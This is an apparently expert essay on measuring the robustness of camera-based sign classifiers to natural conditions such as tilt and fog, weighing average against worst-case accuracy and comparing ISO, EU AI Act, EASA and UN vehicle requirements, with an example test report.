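Developers usually know something about the conditions a camera will meet, but not everything. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* deals with decisions of this kind. In the summary on SciSpace, the decision maker has a set C of probability distributions instead of a single one and gives each action f the value

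J(f) = min over P in C of E_P [ u(f) ]

where u measures how good the outcome is. The decision maker then picks the action with the highest value. Like non-parametric probabilistic robustness, this gives an ordinary average if C contains one distribution and the worst case if C contains every distribution.

A useful set lies between these extremes. Suppose the developer trusts a distribution P for most images, but a fraction ε of them will come from an unknown distribution Q. The true distribution is then

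(1 − ε)P + εQ

and the model's accuracy is

(1 − ε) × accuracy under P + ε × accuracy under Q

The developer knows only that Q stays within the allowed range, so accuracy under Q could be as low as worst-case accuracy. The lowest possible value is therefore

Guaranteed accuracy = (1 − ε) × average accuracy + ε × worst-case accuracy

This is the combined score with λ = ε. The worst case now has a weight even though nobody is attacking, and that weight is the share of conditions the developer can't account for.

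If the developer expects upright images, the CIFAR-10 classifiers have these guaranteed accuracies:

| Unknown fraction ε | Standard | Worst-of-10 | Pixel-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% | 91.3% | 80.2% |
| 1% | 91.7% | 91.1% | 79.5% |
| 2% | 90.8% | 90.9% | 78.7% |
| 5% | 88.1% | 90.2% | 76.5% |
| 10% | 83.6% | 89.1% | 72.8% |

A developer who can't account for 2% of images should choose worst-of-10 training. This seems the best argument for giving the worst case some weight without an attacker. It also limits that weight, since few developers would say that they know nothing about 44.7% of the images, the share that would justify pixel-adversarial training if the rest were randomly rotated and shifted. (The word "guaranteed" is slightly too strong for these figures, because the grid can miss failures.)

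### When good records exist

The argument weakens as the developer's records improve. Suppose a manufacturer checks 160 randomly chosen cameras and finds them all upright. By the 3/p rule, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.9% of its cameras are tilted, which is roughly the break-even weight. If it checks 1,000 and finds them all upright, the limit falls to 0.3%. The guaranteed accuracies are then 92.4% for standard training and 91.3% for worst-of-10, so the manufacturer should choose the standard classifier.

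If some of the cameras turn out to be tilted, their measured angles belong in P. The developer can then count those angles in the average as often as they occur, without adding a worst-case weight for them. The same applies to fog or low sun in a region with long weather records and good data on when people drive.

Records justify a small ε only while conditions stay the same. Measurements of a thousand cameras from one supplier are weak evidence about the next supplier's brackets, and weather records from Arizona don't help with a launch in Norway. After such a change, a developer might reasonably raise ε until new measurements are available.

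### When the per-image worst case is too pessimistic

The table of guaranteed accuracies gives each image in the ε share its own worst condition, as if someone had tested the model before choosing the conditions. Robey and colleagues make a similar objection to worst-case training, arguing that it can overcompensate for rare events because it doesn't distinguish between perturbations.

If Q describes weather or a bad batch of brackets, Q doesn't depend on the image, and the right score for the ε share is accuracy in the worst shared condition. Engstrom and colleagues don't report that figure, but it must lie roughly between the grid and random accuracies, which are 2.80% and 60.93% for the standard classifier and 69.17% and 92.35% for worst-of-10 training. The gain from worst-of-10 training is therefore between 8 and 90 points, and its break-even weight is between 1.4% and 13.4%. A developer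 with an ε of 5% can't tell which classifier to choose without measuring accuracy at each shared angle and shift. For pixel-adversarial training, the gain could be negative.

Letting Q choose the images as well would be even more pessimistic, but the developer would then rank all models with at least one failure by average accuracy alone. Q could put all its probability on a single image and condition that the model gets wrong. The model would score zero on the ε share, leaving a guaranteed accuracy of (1 − ε) times its average.

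The developer can also restrict Q, for example by requiring the minimum spread of camera tilts described earlier. This raises the guaranteed accuracy of any model that fails only in a few narrow ranges of angles, and may change which model ranks first. But Q never includes conditions outside the tested range. If the range stops at 30° and a loose bracket lets a camera hang at 45°, the guarantee doesn't apply, however large ε is.

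## What standards and regulators ask for

A developer who has chosen a model must still convince an assessor that the choice was reasonable. The international standards body ISO is writing a document on this kind of test, ISO/IEC 24029-3, which covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The draft is dated 8 December 2025 (ISO, 2025), and voting closed on 28 April 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*. ISO still listed it as under development in June, and *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 AI*, a page from the European standards project StandICT.eu, still listed it as a draft in September, so its requirements may change.

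### The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3

Under the draft, a developer first identifies which perturbations can occur in the intended domain of use. For a self-driving car, this means breaking the environment into weather, lighting and road conditions. The developer describes the type, variability and intensity of each perturbation, justifies the description, and sets thresholds before testing. The developer must then test each perturbation separately where possible, and also test "meaningful combinations".

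The draft doesn't define "meaningful", so a developer could take it to mean possible, likely or dangerous. The choice matters because most of the failing weather settings that Li and colleagues found were combinations.

ISO defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which sounds like a worst-case requirement. But the draft's main methods all measure rates over test data:

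| Method | The model passes if |
|---|---|
| Performance drop | its performance falls by less than a threshold between normal and abnormal conditions |
| Targeted test | the share of tests it fails is below a threshold |
| Reliability estimate | the estimated probability of a failure is below a critical probability |

The draft includes lighting and weather among its examples for the first method. For the third, it cites the splitting methods of Webb et al. and Tit et al. The developer chooses every threshold, and the draft gives no numbers.

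A performance drop can be misleading on its own. Randomly rotating and shifting each image once lowered the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 classifier by 32 points, and that of their classifier trained against adversarial pixel changes by 22. If a standard allowed a drop of at most 25 points, only the adversarially trained classifier would pass, although it is less accurate both with and without the perturbation.

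None of the three pass rules includes a confidence interval either. A developer could therefore claim to meet a threshold of one failure in 1,000 after 100 tests without a failure, although it takes about 3,000 such tests to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below that threshold.

The draft comes closest to worst-case testing when it requires the model to meet a threshold in each part of the domain. Suppose 2% of a test set is foggy, and a model misreads half of the foggy images and 1% of the others. Its overall failure rate is about 2%, so it meets a threshold of 3%. If the developer treats fog as a separate part of the domain with the same threshold, the model fails because its failure rate there is 50%. Developers may choose how to divide the domain, but they have to justify the division.

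A very fine division causes a different problem, since an adequate model can fail a part by chance. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of 20 parts, and the results are independent, it has only a 36% chance of passing them all.

The draft also requires developers to keep collecting data that represent actual use and to retest against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. This should reveal changes that a test before release can't, such as a change in the weather or in the supplier of camera brackets.

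### Gradient attacks on fog and rotation

ISO's draft treats adversarial robustness as part of in-domain robustness, which covers special conditions that can occur within the intended domain, including rare events. This is questionable for a camera that nobody attacks, because its domain will include fog but probably never a carefully designed pixel pattern.

To measure adversarial robustness, the draft suggests counting misclassifications under "a fixed maximum input perturbation". It names two gradient attacks. The fast gradient sign method takes one step:

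x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

Each pixel moves up or down by ε brightness levels, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps. After each step, it moves any pixel that has gone beyond the limit back to the limit.

A limit on pixel changes doesn't work for fog. At a visibility of 100 m, about 22% of a sign's light reaches a camera at the wet-road stopping distance. If a dark part of the sign has a brightness of 20 and the fog has a brightness of 200, the camera records

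0.22 × 20 + 0.78 × 200 ≈ 160

The pixel has changed by about 140 levels. A limit of 8 levels would exclude this fog, and a limit of 140 would let an attack repaint the sign.

The tester could instead limit the angle or fog density and use gradients to search within that range. But gradient search works poorly for rotations and shifts. If the test allowed errors on up to 40% of images, Engstrom and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 classifier would pass under their gradient search and fail badly under their grid search.

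Fog density alone might be easier for a gradient search, but a tester can try a hundred densities instead. A gradient search also requires a differentiable fog formula or renderer, so testers can't use it on photographs of real fog.

The draft presents these attacks as options, so a developer can follow the draft while using a grid or an adaptive search instead. The final standard would be more useful if it recommended grid or adaptive search for natural perturbations and kept gradient attacks for pixel changes.

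### Proving that no condition causes an error

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023) covers formal methods, which use mathematics to check whether a network has a property for every input in a stated region. The result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer.

A small example shows how such a method can be inconclusive even when the model never fails. Let b be a change in brightness between −0.3 and 0.3. A network gives "stop" a score of 2 + b and "speed limit" a score of 1.5 + b, so "stop" always wins by 0.5. A simple form of abstract interpretation, one of the methods in the standard, calculates the range of each score separately:

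| Brightness change | Score for "stop" | Score for "speed limit" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 1.7 to 2.3 | 1.2 to 1.8 | inconclusive |
| −0.3 to 0 | 1.7 to 2.0 | 1.2 to 1.5 | proof |
| 0 to 0.3 | 2.0 to 2.3 | 1.5 to 1.8 | proof |

In the first row, the lowest possible score for "stop" is below the highest for "speed limit", so the method can't rule out an error. Splitting the range in two solves the problem.

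This proof also covers the conditions between the points a grid would test. But splitting takes much more computation as parameters are added. Halving the range of each parameter gives 8 pieces for the three parameters of a rotation and a shift, but far too many to check for Nugent and Deng's 69 parameters. ISO acknowledges that formal methods can be hard to scale.

For natural perturbations, a proof covers only the chosen images and the formula that alters them. A developer who proves that a classifier correctly reads 1,000 photographs of signs at every tilt up to 5° has found its exact worst-case accuracy on those photographs. The proof doesn't guarantee that the classifier will correctly read a sign in a new photograph, or that the formula produces the same pictures as a real tilted camera.

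### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act separates natural causes from attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fourth paragraph, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires them to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page puts adversarial examples and poisoned training data under cybersecurity. If a classifier misreads a stop sign because its pole is bent, the error is therefore a matter of robustness if a lorry bent the pole and of cybersecurity if somebody bent it to fool the classifier.

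Article 15 doesn't settle which score to use. Its phrase "as resilient as possible" could support a worst-case search, but a developer could argue that "appropriate" lets them consider how rarely a condition occurs. It is also unclear whether ordinary fog counts as an error, fault or inconsistency. If it doesn't, a misreading in fog may still breach the accuracy requirement. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

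Article 9, on risk management, gives testers more guidance. It requires developers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. A maximum failure probability fits this description well, but worst-case accuracy alone does not, because it doesn't account for how likely each condition is.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote face recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly.

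Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, because the AI Act leaves them to their own safety laws. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same group and requires the European Commission to add matching requirements to machinery law by August 2028. In aviation, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules.

The technical standards behind Article 15 are also late. A developer who follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially listed, is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

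The plan for robustness has changed too. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025) describes a draft standard on accuracy and robustness that was open for comment until January 2026. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) listed EN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency instead. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, shows that work on a separate robustness standard, EN 18229-5, began on 4 August 2026.

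According to DIN, a different working group is writing the cybersecurity standard, whose draft covers adversarial examples. Neither group is clearly responsible for a worst-case search over fog, which applies an attacker's methods to a natural condition. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let AI standards skip the final vote if the earlier consultation goes well, and to address comments in the next version. The first robustness standard could therefore be published with weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out.

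### Road vehicles and aircraft

For cars, the most relevant published standard is ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, low sun might wash out a working camera's image, the sign reader might then miss a stop sign, and the car might enter a junction without braking. A condition that can start such a chain of events, like the low sun here, is called a triggering condition. Cyberattacks are left to other standards.

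ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to analyse the known hazardous scenarios and reduce their risk, then look for unknown ones until there is enough evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Searching turns unknown hazards into known ones, and sampling helps estimate that remaining risk. A failure doesn't automatically disqualify the car, because the developer may be able to show that the failure is rare or harmless enough.

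ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach to AI components in road vehicles. It covers a component's safety requirements, its training and test data, and the argument that the evidence is sufficient. It doesn't prescribe one robustness score for every component.

The European aviation regulator EASA goes further towards covering every condition. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning asks applicants to define an operational design domain, show that their data are complete and representative, and verify that the trained model is stable across the whole domain and robust in adverse conditions. These are objectives in a guidance document, and applicants still have to propose how to meet them. The icing rules, by comparison, specify how much water an aircraft must cope with at each temperature and drop size.

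The newest road rules are the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, which the United Nations' vehicle-standards forum adopted on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules are in two documents. One is UN Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The other is Global Technical Regulation 26, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026).

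Manufacturers must make a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. The evidence must include simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and manufacturers must keep monitoring vehicles after release (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that drafted the rules, said the rules rely more on such evidence than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

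This approach lets a manufacturer choose tests that suit its own cameras and roads, but two manufacturers could search very different ranges of fog and both present a convincing case. A guidance document on what counts as evidence was due for further work in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### "Reasonably foreseeable" as a limit

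The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" limits what a developer has to consider without requiring a probability for every condition. A low sun is foreseeable on any road that runs east to west, even if nobody has counted how often drivers face it.

An older UN rule turns the phrase into a formula. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, forbids the system to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". If a slower vehicle cuts in at a steady speed, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever

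time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second, 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared, and 0.35 is a delay in seconds. At a closing speed of 12 m/s, the limit is 1.35 seconds. The car must avoid a collision in every cut-in beyond that limit, however rare. The requirement does not cover closer cut-ins, where a crash may be unavoidable. It is a worst-case requirement within a limited range, and a regulator could write a similar one for visibility and distance to a sign.

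Without such a formula, the limit can discourage testing. A developer who searches and finds that the classifier fails at 12° can no longer call the failure unforeseeable, but one who never searched might still try to. An assessor can reduce this incentive by asking what a competent search would have found. Nugent and Deng's renderer is fast enough for five million tries in four hours, so a developer has little excuse for missing a failure that would have turned up in the first thousand.

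A search can also find combinations that hardly anyone will meet, such as a leaning sign behind a cracked windscreen in thick fog. Each condition is foreseeable, but that doesn't make it reasonable to require a car to handle all three at once. The developer should either get evidence of how often the conditions coincide or, if the car can detect the combination, exclude it from the operational design domain.

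The documents differ in which conditions a developer has to cover:

| Document | Conditions to cover |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Every input in a stated region, which includes the worst condition |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3, draft | A representative sample from each part of the domain |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Reasonably foreseeable risks, with no prescribed score |
| ISO 21448 | Foreseeable triggering conditions, plus a search for unknown ones |
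| ISO/PAS 8800 | The same, with data that represent the AI component's inputs |
| EASA's concept paper | A representative sample, stability across the whole domain, and adverse conditions |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | Enough conditions to show that the risk isn't unreasonable |

### What a test report should state

Because so much is left to the developer, an assessor depends on the test report. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes a process from the French research programme Confiance.ai in which the developer first states the largest acceptable change in the model's behaviour at a given intensity of perturbation. If the model narrowly fails, the tester can reduce the intensity until it passes, which is something for an assessor to watch for.

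This is a sensible way to find a model's limits, but the report must still state the original requirement and that the model failed it. The method also assumes that milder conditions are safer, which isn't true of a classifier that reads a sign at 30° but misreads it at 11°.

The following entries, with invented results, would let an assessor judge a test of camera tilt:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
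| System | Sign reader version 4.2, on the car's own camera and processor |
| Control of the conditions | Nobody chooses the tilt or the light; a separate security test covers stickers |
| Range and source | Tilt up to 5° either way, from the bracket's tolerance; day and dusk, from the operational design domain |
| Frequencies and source | Tilts of 400 cameras in service; dusk as 8% of driving, from fleet logs |
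| Definition of an error | Wrong or missing label on a single photograph |
| Requirement | At least 95% correct at every tilt, by day and at dusk; set six weeks before testing |
| Images | 2,000 signs from 40 towns, none in the training data; tilts made by rotating wider photographs |
| Average accuracy | 97.0% (95% confidence interval 96.2% to 97.7%) |
| Lowest accuracy in a shared condition | 95.6% at 4° right at dusk, remeasured on 2,000 new signs (94.6% to 96.4%) |
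| Search | 41 tilts per sign in each light, 82 tries in all |
| Worst-case accuracy found | 90.2%, with all 196 failing signs attached |
| Checks on failures | People could read all 196 signs; a real tilted camera reproduced 17 of 20 failures |
| Not tested | Fog, dirty lenses, tilts above 5°, and the effect of errors on the car's driving |

The model's measured accuracy of 95.6% meets the requirement, but its true accuracy in that condition could be below 95%. If the tester used 6,000 new signs and got the same accuracy, the whole confidence interval would be above 95%. An assessor may reasonably ask for this larger test before approving the car. The worst-case accuracy of 90.2% doesn't breach the requirement, which concerns accuracy over many signs in a shared condition, but the developer can examine the 196 failures for a common cause.

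The report should identify the processor because moving a network to different hardware or numerical precision can change its robustness. ISO's draft recommends checking for such changes before deployment.

An assessor should also run some tests that the developer hasn't seen, using a different search from the one used in training. A model can look almost faultless when tested with the search it was trained on, as Nugent and Deng's chair-finding networks did.
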